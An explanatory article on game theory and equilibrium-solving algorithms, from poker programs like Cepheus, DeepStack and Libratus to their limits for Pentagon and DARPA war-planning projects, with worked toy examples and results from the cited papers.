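# How far success at solving games transfers to real adversarial military planning

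## What does it mean to solve a game, and what would military planners want from a solver?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann proved its founding theorem in 1928, and by the early 1950s American officers were comparing the theory with their own staff procedures. For a long time it was more useful for thinking than for calculating, because a full card game, let alone a campaign, was far too big to work out. Computers have changed that for games. Programs now beat the best human players at poker, Stratego and other games of hidden information, and the United States military is paying for attempts to use the same methods on war plans. A program that "solves" a game finds less than the word suggests, and how much the military can expect from these methods depends first on what the program does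 find.

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves available to each of them at every point, a rule for what each player gets to see, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each possible ending is for each player. It may also include chance events, such as shuffling cards. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. In poker, a player who holds two kings could be in any of many positions and cannot tell which, because the opponent's hand is hidden. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021), which describes a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, groups positions that a player cannot tell apart into one *information state*. A *strategy* is a complete plan that fixes what a player does, or with what probabilities, in every information state. This is much more than soldiers mean by a plan, since a strategy in this sense would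 have to cover every turn the fighting could take.

The probabilities are needed because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who always picks rock loses every round once the opponent notices. Picking each of the three at random with probability one third prevents this, because there is no pattern to exploit. Theorists call a plan that uses chance in this way a *mixed strategy*.

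A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one given, fixed strategy. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', nobody gains by changing alone, and the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. Equilibrium has a special force in a *two-player zero-sum game*, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The reason is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states in roughly this form. Write $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for player 1's average payoff when the two players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Then there is a number $v$ such that

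$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v.$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. Because the two sides of the equation are equal, a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing if the enemy learns it, provided the enemy cannot also predict the strategy's random choices. The number $v$ is the *game value*, the average result each player can guarantee however well the other plays.

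*Exploitability* is the amount a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the game value, so an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A *solver* is a program that computes an equilibrium or an approximation to one, and in practice researchers call a game solved when the remaining exploitability is too small to matter. Solvers can be very exact in small games. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents, uses Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards and 936 information states, and reports exploitability below one millionth after a million rounds of computation. Researchers can seldom measure exploitability in large games, because finding the best response is itself a huge calculation. Schmid and colleagues measured it in small games but judged their program at full-size games by its match results. These are weaker evidence, because they show only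 how a strategy fares against the opponents it played, who may not have included the worst possible one.

### Ten shelters, three warheads

Suppose a mobile missile launcher hides in one of 10 identical shelters. The attacker cannot see inside them and fires three warheads in a single salvo, each certain to destroy one shelter. If the salvo destroys the launcher, the attacker scores 1 and the launcher's crew loses 1; otherwise both score 0. The crew has 10 moves, and the attacker has 120, the number of ways to choose three shelters out of 10.

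Either side can be exploited if it always makes the same choice. If the crew always uses shelter 4 and the attacker finds out, every attack succeeds. If the attacker always hits shelters 1, 2 and 3, the crew can stay safe in shelter 4. For any pair of fixed choices, one side would have done better by choosing differently.

Now suppose the crew chooses its shelter at random, each with probability 1/10. Any three shelters the attacker picks then contain the launcher with probability 3/10, so the attacker cannot do better than 30%. Suppose the attacker also chooses at random, with equal probability, among the 120 sets of three shelters. Each shelter belongs to 36 of those sets, and 36/120 is 3/10, so the attacker gets 30% wherever the crew hides. The game value is therefore 30%, because the attacker can guarantee that chance and the crew can prevent a higher one. *All or Nothing Caching Games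 with Bounded Queries* (Pálvölgyi, 2017) treats the general problem of treasures hidden behind doors. With one treasure, $n$ doors and $k$ guesses, the searcher's chance under best play is $k/n$, by the same argument.

A perfect solver could only keep this attacker's chance of success from falling below 30%. The crew's lottery holds every opponent to that figure, even one with unlimited computing power, because computation cannot reveal where the launcher is. A fourth warhead would raise the chance to 40%. With the original three, a sensor that always revealed which half of the shelters held the launcher would raise it to three in five, or 60%. But each of these changes the game, and a solver only finds the best way to play the game it is given. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed Gamebreaker, a project on game balance at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, drew a similar distinction.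 He wrote, Defense Daily reported, that video-game companies want balance while military strategists "deliberately explore technologies that maximize imbalance". Defenders can change the game too. Time's *Wanted* describes a $40 billion American scheme of the early 1980s to shuttle MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners would have had to target every shelter to be sure of success.

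A program can guarantee itself only the game value, so any winnings beyond that come from the other side's mistakes. The shelter example shows two kinds of mistakes. Suppose the crew can also park in the open, where a drone would spot the launcher and one warhead would destroy it. A sensible crew never does this, so the game value stays at 30%. If a crew does it one night in five, an attacker playing the equilibrium strategy destroys the launcher 44% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3). The attacker gains the extra 14 percentage points without needing to know the crew's habits.

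An equilibrium strategy gains nothing from other mistakes. A crew might prefer the shelter nearest the road and use it 20% of the time, spreading the rest evenly over the other nine. Its strategy then has an exploitability of nearly 8 points, because an attacker who always hits the roadside shelter and any two others succeeds 37.8% of the time. The equilibrium attacker, who hits every shelter equally often, still succeeds exactly 30% of the time. To profit from the crew's habit, the attacker has to stop choosing targets at random and favour the roadside shelter. If it keeps hitting the same three shelters, a crew that notices can cut its success to zero. *StratFormer* states that in zero-sum games generally, a best response to an inaccurate model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), another paper on exploiting weak opponents, measures both the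 benefit and the risk relative to the game value. "Gain" is how far above that value a strategy scores against a modelled opponent, and exploitability is how far below it a perfect opponent could push the score.

Schmid and colleagues call equilibrium play "perfect defence", a useful reminder not to read too much into a victory over champions. In two-player poker the players take turns in the better seat, so the rules favour neither and the game value is zero. A program's winnings over a long match therefore measure how far its human opponents were from playing perfectly. A *decisive strategy*, however, is a plan that all but guarantees victory whatever the opponent does. It exists only when the game value is close to certain victory, which in the shelter game requires nearly as many warheads as shelters.

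### Chicken, and the limits of the guarantee

All of this leans on the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain. In the game of Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Give a driver +1 for holding course while the other swerves, −1 for being the one who swerves, 0 if both do, and −10 for a crash:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
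| **A swerves** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: +1 |
| **A drives on** | A: +1, B: −1 | A: −10, B: −10 |

The drivers have opposed interests about who swerves and a shared interest in not crashing. In each of the two equilibria without chance, one driver drives on and the other swerves. "Drive on" is therefore an equilibrium strategy for both drivers, but if both follow it, they crash. This kind of mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where, as Schmid and colleagues note, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. For example, the shelter attacker may draw from all 120 sets of three, or only from the ten sets of neighbours (1-2-3, 2-3-4 and so on round to 10-1-2), and both lotteries do equally well against the crew's.

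Chicken also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player drives on with probability 1/10 and averages −0.1. Playing this strategy does not protect a player if the opponent departs from it. If A keeps to it while B always drives on, B still averages −0.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), but A's average falls to −1.9. A's best worst-case payoff comes from always swerving, which guarantees at least −1, but an opponent who knows A will swerve will drive on every time.

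Some military encounters are close to zero-sum, such as a salvo fired at a launcher, where the two sides have little shared interest in the outcome. Wars as a whole are different, since both governments may prefer a ceasefire to another year of losses, and nuclear powers share an interest in not destroying each other. An article on human-machine teaming from the Australian Army Research Centre points out that the systems for chess, Go and poker assume a purely competitive relationship with the adversary.

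Allies and third parties also make a game harder to solve. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* contrasts two-player zero-sum games, where computing time grows manageably with the size of the game, with multiplayer and non-zero-sum games, where the problem is "PPAD-hard" and most theorists believe no fast general method exists. Equilibrium play can still do well in multiplayer games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports such a result in its title, but notes that these agents have no worst-case guarantee. Their success was against particular opponents in a particular game, so a planner who wants protection against an unknown enemy cannot rely on it as they could on a worst-case guarantee.

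### What planners ask for

Military staff work has long resembled equilibrium reasoning. American doctrine told a commander to choose the course of action, or candidate plan, that promised most in view of what the enemy was *able* to do. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, examined two battle decisions of the Second World War and found this conservative rule close to von Neumann's, which is to assume the enemy will make the most damaging reply to each plan and then choose the plan with the least bad result. A commander could also use game theory to see the risk of planning around what the enemy *intended* to do, which is the risk taken by the attacker who aims at the roadside shelter. Haywood thought mixed strategies, which choose among plans at random, were harder to apply, though perhaps useful to small units. One likely difficulty is that a commander would have to justify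 a randomly chosen plan after a defeat.

*Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003), a US Army monograph, reworks the 1914 Tannenberg campaign as a table of opposing courses of action, with a number in each cell for what the result is worth. Cantwell observes that such a table is easy to solve once it exists. The hard part is reducing a complex military situation to one. Cantwell proposed ten steps for arriving at the numbers, and remarked that "no microchip exists to determine the optimal solution of a military conflict".

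In May 2026 the Pentagon published a research topic seeking something like that microchip. The topic falls under Small Business Innovation Research, the programme through which US agencies pay small firms for development work, and Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* lists the Strategic Capabilities Office as a sponsor. According to the text, which G2Xchange reproduces, human staffs explore only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible courses of action for either side. The topic calls for software that computes approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games of imperfect information. The software must learn by *self-play*, playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, inside detailed simulations and without prior assumptions about enemy tactics. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) reports that bidders had until 24 June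 to document a mature prototype with measured results against expert human teams.

The Pentagon set five requirements:

1. The plans must be demonstrably better than those of expert human planners, and the "paramount" test is whether they defeat experienced red teams, the specialists who play the enemy.
2. Commanders must be able to understand the reasons for a plan, which has to consist of modular pieces familiar from doctrine.
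3. The same design must stretch from a single air combat to operations with thousands of assets at sea, on land and in the air.
4. It should run on a workstation or a small cluster with ordinary processors.
5. It must be able to give a usable strategy whenever someone interrupts it, and a better one if left to run.

The first requirement fits poorly with the request for an equilibrium, because a red team is only a sample of opponents. A plan may beat every available red team and still have a large weakness that none of them found, whereas low exploitability means that no such weakness exists. A flawless solver could also score badly. If the scenario is as lopsided as the shelter game, a perfect attacker fails seven times in ten against a competent defender, and an evaluator who counts only victories would penalize the solver for the scenario's odds. A fair test would compare the program with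 human planners who fight from the same side of the same scenario, then give a red team time and money to look for weaknesses in the program's plan.

Self-play spares the staff from guessing which plan the enemy will choose, but somebody must still decide what weapons the enemy has, what it can see, what each clash does to both forces and what each side is trying to achieve. Cantwell's problem therefore recurs in building the *simulator*, the software that applies the rules and returns the result of each move. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the roboticist Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that the celebrated game results all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Somebody must also define the payoffs, which in poker are the chips won or lost. Under a Special Operations Command topic of July 2026, summarised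 in Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026), the contractor must produce game-theoretic courses of action for a swarm of at least 200 drones and turn the commander's intent into a formal utility function.

DARPA wants something a little different. Its DISCORD programme, which opened for proposals in May 2026, aims to give commanders a portfolio of diverse strategies instead of a single optimised one. Commanders would use their own judgement to choose among them, in ways that DARPA's *DISCORD* says adversaries cannot "accurately predict". This resembles a mixed strategy but lacks the probabilities that make a mixed strategy hard to exploit. Without them, an attacker who has ten good target lists but favours one is still predictable. Jason Les, a professional poker player who lost to a poker program, told CBS News for *Can AI be trusted in warfare?* that a program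 can stick to playing a certain hand 13% of the time, a discipline he thought beyond a human mind.

The same broadcast quotes Tuomas Sandholm, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist behind that program, as saying that his group's techniques were for games of imperfect information in general, not poker specifically. The Defense Department evidently takes the idea seriously. It chose Sandholm as one of ten Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows for 2023, an award for basic research worth $3 million over five years. Carnegie Mellon University's *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows* describes his subject as unified, scalable computational game theory. A basic research grant suggests that the department thinks the methods can be developed further, but it is little evidence that they already work in war.

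### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A claim that AI has "solved" a war game may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

The most modest claim is that a program wins a game. Match results support this claim, and low exploitability is stronger evidence for it. Either way, the claim holds only for the rules as the programmers wrote them.

A stronger claim is that a program improves a plan, meaning that forces who follow its advice would do better in the real situation than forces who follow their own staff. The plan need not be optimal. If a staff never targets shelter 10, its guaranteed chance of success is zero, because the crew may always be there. A solver that raises that guarantee to 30% is a large improvement, even though most attacks will still fail. The improvement carries over to the real situation only if the real shelters resemble the ones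 in the simulator.

The strongest claim is that a program finds a decisive strategy. A program might uncover one that nobody had suspected, but it cannot create one where the game value is low. Anyone can work out the value of the shelter game by hand, but no general staff knows the value of a war between large modern forces. Human planners might be able to guarantee only an even chance in a conflict where perfect play would guarantee far more, and they couldn't know it. A solver that closed this gap would appear to both sides to have changed the odds, even though the value of the game had stayed the same.

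## How do poker programs beat professionals, and what does abstraction cost them?

Researchers used poker to develop many of today's methods for computing equilibria in games with hidden information. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. The *limit* version fixes the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices, and the game has about $10^{14}$ decision points. In the *no-limit* version, a player may bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. One program has all but solved the limit game. Others have beaten professionals at no-limit. For years, however, the usual way of shrinking the no-limit game to a manageable size left programs with enormous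 weaknesses that their match results did not reveal.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb on average, because folding loses a full big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizeable.

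### Keeping score of mistakes

Most of these programs rely on *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program running CFR plays against itself, choosing randomly at first. For each action in every information state, it keeps a running total, called the action's *regret*, of how much more that action would have earned than the mixture of actions the program was using at the time. It weights each addition to the total by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that state if the player tried to reach it. This "counterfactual" weighting lets the program improve its play even in situations that its current strategy avoids.

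The program then applies a rule called regret matching, which ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regret. Suppose that raising, calling and folding have cumulative regrets of 6, 3 and −2. The positive regrets add up to 9, so the program raises with probability 6/9, or 2/3, calls with probability 1/3 and never folds. If no action had positive regret, it would choose each action with equal probability.

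Suppose that, against the opponent's current strategy, raising would lose 3 chips, calling would win 3 and folding would lose 1. The program's mixture earns 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 3 = −1 chip on average. Raising does 2 chips worse than the mixture, calling does 4 better and folding matches it. If we take the weight as 1 for simplicity, the totals become 4, 7 and −2, and in the next round the program raises with probability 4/11 and calls with probability 7/11.

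This bookkeeping tracks regret separately in each information state. Zinkevich and colleagues' main result is that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets in those states, so the method can limit overall regret without calculating it for the whole game. Overall regret is how much better the best single fixed strategy would have done over all the rounds. Their upper bound on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

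Low regret leads to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game for a reason that takes only a few lines. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff over all the rounds, and let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the two players' average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)\le\bar u+\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\ge\bar u-\varepsilon.$$

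The left-hand bound means that no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than $\varepsilon$ above what it actually got. The right-hand bound is the same statement about player 2, whose gains are player 1's losses. The game value is at most the left-hand maximum, so it is at most $\bar u+\varepsilon$. Player 1's average strategy guarantees at least $\bar u-\varepsilon$, so its exploitability is at most $2\varepsilon$. The same limit applies to player 2's average strategy.

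The proof applies to the average strategies, and the strategies in individual rounds may never settle down. In rock, paper, scissors, if one player drifts towards paper, the other gains by playing scissors, which in turn makes rock a good reply. The two players can keep cycling this way while the average frequency of each move approaches one third.

### The game that a computer nearly solved

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 article in *Science*, used a faster variant called CFR+ on the whole of limit hold'em. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero. In the example above, folding's total would go from −2 to 0, so folding would return to the mixture the first time it did better than the alternatives, without first having to make up the deficit. The researchers also found that the current strategy became hard to exploit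 without averaging, and used it as their solution.

The calculation ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, or about 900 years on a single processor core. It passed through the entire game 1,579 times and, even with compression, filled 10.9 terabytes of disk. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to show that the strategy is imperfect. Somebody who played the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The solution also established that the dealer has the better seat, with an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb.

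Cepheus gave researchers a nearly perfect opponent for testing older programs. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the annual computer poker competition, lost only 22.5 mbb to Cepheus in its 2008 version and 18.9 mbb in its 2009 version. But its exploitability, the amount it would lose to the worst possible opponent, rose from 267 mbb to 441 mbb between the two versions. For the 2009 version, its designers had used a technique that allowed a more detailed model of the game but had no worst-case guarantee.

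### Merging cards and rounding bets

No-limit hold'em is far too big for the method used to build Cepheus, so programmers solve a smaller game instead. They make this smaller game, called an *abstraction*, by merging situations or dropping moves.

Card abstraction sorts hands into "buckets" and plays all the hands in a bucket the same way. Even for the limit game, Zinkevich and colleagues used ten buckets in each betting round, which reduced $3.19\times10^{14}$ information states to 57 million. They sorted hands by the expected square of their final chance of winning rather than by the expected chance. For example, one hand might be certain to end up with an even chance, while another is equally likely to become unbeatable or worthless. Both have an expected chance of one half, but the expected square is 0.25 for the steady hand and 0.5 for the speculative one. The metric therefore tends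 to separate them, which matters because good players bet them differently. Many later abstractions also discard information about some of the earlier cards to save memory, so hands that reached the same strength in different ways can share a bucket.

Bet abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, usually multiples of the pot. The opponent may still bet any amount, so the program needs a translation rule for bets that its model lacks. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found in 2013 that earlier rules were highly exploitable and proposed the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. If the nearest bets in the model are $A$ and $B$ pots and the opponent bets $x$ pots, the program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

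$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and otherwise as $B$. A program whose model contains bets of one pot and two pots, facing a bet of 1.5 pots, gets $f = (0.5\times2)/(1\times2.5) = 0.4$. It responds as if to a one-pot bet 40% of the time and as if to a two-pot bet the other 60%.

The rule follows from the arithmetic of bluffing, which explains why the odds are uneven even though 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2. A bluffer who bets $x$ pots wins one pot if the defender folds and loses $x$ pots if the defender calls. In a simple model of poker, calling with probability $1/(1+x)$ makes the bluff break even. The right calling rates are therefore one half against a one-pot bet, one third against a two-pot bet and two fifths against a 1.5-pot bet. Mixing the first two rates 40:60 gives 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3, which is two fifths. Equal odds would make the program call slightly too often.

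But the rule cannot correct the program's assumptions about later rounds. If the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 150, a call makes the pot 400. The program's stored strategy for the next round was computed for a pot of 300 or 500, so it will size its bets and estimate its risks for the wrong pot. An opponent can choose bets that make this error as large as possible.

### When a more detailed model gives a worse strategy

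Adding detail to the model can make the resulting strategy more exploitable, as Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. They used Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough for exact measurements. When neither player in the model could tell a private jack from a queen, the strategy's exploitability was 272 thousandths of a bet. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, it rose to 360. In a no-limit version, exploitability was 238 when the model's only bet was all-in (every remaining chip), and 373 when both players could also make a pot-sized bet.

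A small table from the paper shows how this can happen. Read it as a defender choosing between postures A and B while an attacker chooses among four attacks, with the defender's payoff in each cell:

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c | Attack d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Posture A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Posture B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

With all four attacks in the model, the defender does best by choosing B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If the staff list only attacks a and b, any mixture that uses B at least 5/8 of the time looks equally good, and each guarantees at least 3.75 against the real attacker. Adding attack c, which is also real, gives the model a single solution that uses B only 6/11 of the time, and an attacker who chooses d holds that strategy to 3.27. The result is worse because c makes B less attractive, while the model still lacks d, the attack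 that makes A dangerous. Adding options for the defender can also do harm. If the model contains only posture B and attack c, the defender chooses B, which guarantees 5 against any attack. If posture A is added, the model recommends it every time, for an expected payoff of 8, but the real attacker replies with d and reduces the payoff to zero.

Waugh and colleagues prove that if the model already contains everything the opponent can see and do, adding detail on the player's own side never increases exploitability. Poker programs seldom had the computing resources to meet this condition, because a full model of even one player is enormous. Ganzfried and Sandholm also report that a program can improve when its designers include inferior bets in the model and leave out optimal ones.

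These results show that adding detail to a model isn't guaranteed to help, but not that it usually hurts. Apart from the 2009 lapse, Hyperborean's exploitability fell with each new version that Bowling and colleagues measured, from 298 mbb in 2007 to 106 in 2011, and the teams that solved the largest models tended to win the competition. Exploitability also depends on which strategy is chosen within a model. A 2012 program used the same abstract game as the 2011 Hyperborean, but its designers searched for the strategy that was least exploitable in the real game and reduced its exploitability to 37 mbb. This method requires a way to measure performance in the real game, which was possible for limit hold'em but is not possible for a war.

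### Worse than folding every hand

Researchers could not compute a best response in no-limit hold'em, and for years they compared programs only by tournament results. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a substitute that needs little computation, called *local best response*. The tester knows the exact probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. After each action the program takes, the tester works out how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then picks the action with the highest expected gain, crudely assuming that neither side will bet again. Since the tester plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

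| Strategy | Estimated loss to local best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (second place, 2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (third place, 2016) | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Less than 24 mbb separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches. Against Lisý and Bowling's tester, every program lost more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The programs lost even when the tester was allowed only to fold or call.

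Treating different hands as the same caused most of the losses. The tester took nearly all its winnings from Hyperborean 2014 with bets that were already in the program's model, so translation errors could not have been responsible. Avoiding card abstraction did not solve the problem, because it left room for only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tested a very large program that distinguished every hand but modelled only pot-sized and all-in bets. Its exploitability against those two bets was only 90 mbb, but when the tester could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb. Randomised translation reduced this only to 1,981 mbb.

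This weakness matters less in poker, because no human opponent could read the programs' probabilities and nobody had won at anything like these rates in an actual match. But abstraction had removed the protection that an equilibrium strategy gives against an enemy who learns it. An armed force would have to consider that an enemy might steal its planning software, or buy something similar and study it.

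### Solving the hand in progress

The remedy was to compute a fresh, detailed strategy for the part of the game the players have actually reached, called a *subgame*, instead of relying on a stored plan for the whole game. Chess programs have always worked this way, but hidden information makes it risky. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a variant of matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 on average.

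Suppose player 2 has already chosen, and player 1's program solves the rest of the game on the assumption that player 2 followed the equilibrium. Heads wins 1 with probability 2/3 and tails wins 2 with probability 1/3, so either choice, or any mixture of the two, wins 2/3 on average. The program could therefore choose heads every time. A player 2 who anticipates this chooses tails, and player 1 gets nothing. The only mistake in the calculation is the assumption that player 2's earlier behaviour was fixed.

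*Safe* subgame solving removes that assumption. The program starts from a rough plan for the whole game, the *blueprint*, and calculates the payoff the opponent could expect against it with each hidden hand. When the program solves the subgame, it lets the opponent choose, for each hand, whether to play on or take that payoff and leave. The solution must leave the opponent no better off with any hand than the blueprint did, so exploitability cannot rise, but it might also stay the same. If player 1's blueprint in the pennies game is to toss a fair coin, any change would help an opponent who holds heads or one who holds tails, so the safe method keeps the coin toss even though the equilibrium is better.

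DeepStack, from a Canadian and Czech team, recalculates its strategy at every decision. It keeps two lists as the hand proceeds. One gives the probability that it holds each possible hand, given how it has played. The other gives the value its opponent could expect with each possible hand. DeepStack uses these lists to solve a few moves ahead with CFR. Where the calculation stops, a neural network estimates what every hand is worth to both players. The team trained the network on 11 million random poker situations that the team had already solved. Because each calculation starts from the actual pot, DeepStack never has to translate an opponent's bet into a preset size.

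Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of this method is below $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt T$, where $\epsilon$ is the network's largest error, $T$ is the number of CFR rounds, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes when looking ahead, so the proof does not cover its actual play. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 492 mbb per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 of the players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

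Local best response had won thousands of mbb from the older programs but lost more than 350 mbb to DeepStack. The test can miss weaknesses, though. It lost 536 mbb to the program with unmerged cards when it used only the bets in that program's model, although a perfect opponent limited to the same bets would have won 90 mbb.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, which combined both approaches. Its blueprint included many bet sizes and grouped no hands in the first two betting rounds. For the last round, the blueprint sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million buckets, but Libratus used these only to estimate values. From the third round on, or earlier if the pot had grown large enough to shorten what remained, Libratus solved the rest of the game in real time without grouping hands. When the opponent bet an amount outside the model,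 it added that amount and solved again. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) had introduced this method, called *nested* subgame solving, as a replacement for translation.

Libratus still rounded unusual bets in the first two rounds, so professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each night, it picked bet sizes that its opponents had often used in the first round and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed responses to add by morning. These responses were approximate equilibrium strategies and were not based on the players' habits, so they protected it against any opponent.

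In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit poker, including Jason Les, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. This was a harder test than DeepStack's, since the 33 professionals DeepStack played were not specialists in the two-player game. Two years earlier Claudico, an abstraction-based program, had lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand.

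Brown and Sandholm measured how much of the loss from abstraction these techniques recover, using reduced versions of poker in which they could compute exploitability exactly. In the first three rows, both players had the same two bet sizes, so the results reflect only the quality of the card play. In the last row, the opponent could also use a bet that the program's model lacked, and solving was compared with translation.

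| Reduced game | No subgame solving (mbb) | Unsafe (mbb) | Safe (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large, two rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Bet missing from the model | 1,465 | 148 | 119 |

Unsafe solving, which relies on an assumption about the opponent's earlier play, did best in one game but made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable in another. Safe solving helped in every test. For the full game, Brown and Sandholm had only match results. The Libratus blueprint alone roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, losing by 8 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand with a margin of error of 15. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63 mbb per hand.

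### Six players, and poker since

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm reported in *Science* that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Playing against five of them at a time, it won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands. Like Libratus, it combined a blueprint from self-play with search during the hand. Its search used an idea from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Solving early rounds took too much computation for Libratus because its calculations always ran to the end of the hand. The 2018 method stops sooner and lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest, so the program doesn't rely on a single guess about what follows.

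The two-player guarantee does not apply to Pluribus, which plays against five opponents. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium depends on one player's loss being the other's gain, so it fails with six players. Even an exact equilibrium would not protect a player against two opponents acting together. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is therefore its record against the people it played.

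By 2025, two-player poker was no longer the frontier of game research. Limit hold'em has a near-exact solution, and no-limit programs have been better than the best specialists since Libratus, although the evidence for this comes from matches and indirect tests. Researchers still use small poker games to check new methods, but they have turned to games with more hidden information. Kubicek and colleagues noted in 2026 that safe subgame solving had mostly been limited to methods that store a separate entry for every situation. They extended it to strategies held in neural networks, and their program won over 80% of its games of Battleship against an opponent that did no extra computing during play. The formal guarantee requires the opponent's exact best-response values, but they used a network's estimates instead.

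### What the remedy needs

Subgame solving recovers much of the accuracy lost to abstraction, but only under conditions that poker happens to meet. The program must have the rules, including every legal continuation from the current position and the value of each possible ending. DeepStack's training also depended on the rules, because its 11 million examples were situations that a computer could generate and solve at will. A military staff would need a simulator that could start from any point in a campaign and give trustworthy results millions of times.

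The number of things the enemy might be hiding must also be small. DeepStack and Libratus reason about every hand the opponent could hold, and with two private cards there are only 1,326. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In the board game Stratego, a player can set up the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, so programs for it had to search differently. Military problems can involve similarly large numbers. Ten launchers can occupy the 4,600 shelters of the MX scheme in about $10^{30}$ ways. If the shelters are identical, symmetry can simplify the problem, as in the shelter game, but differences in roads, terrain and defences would break that symmetry.

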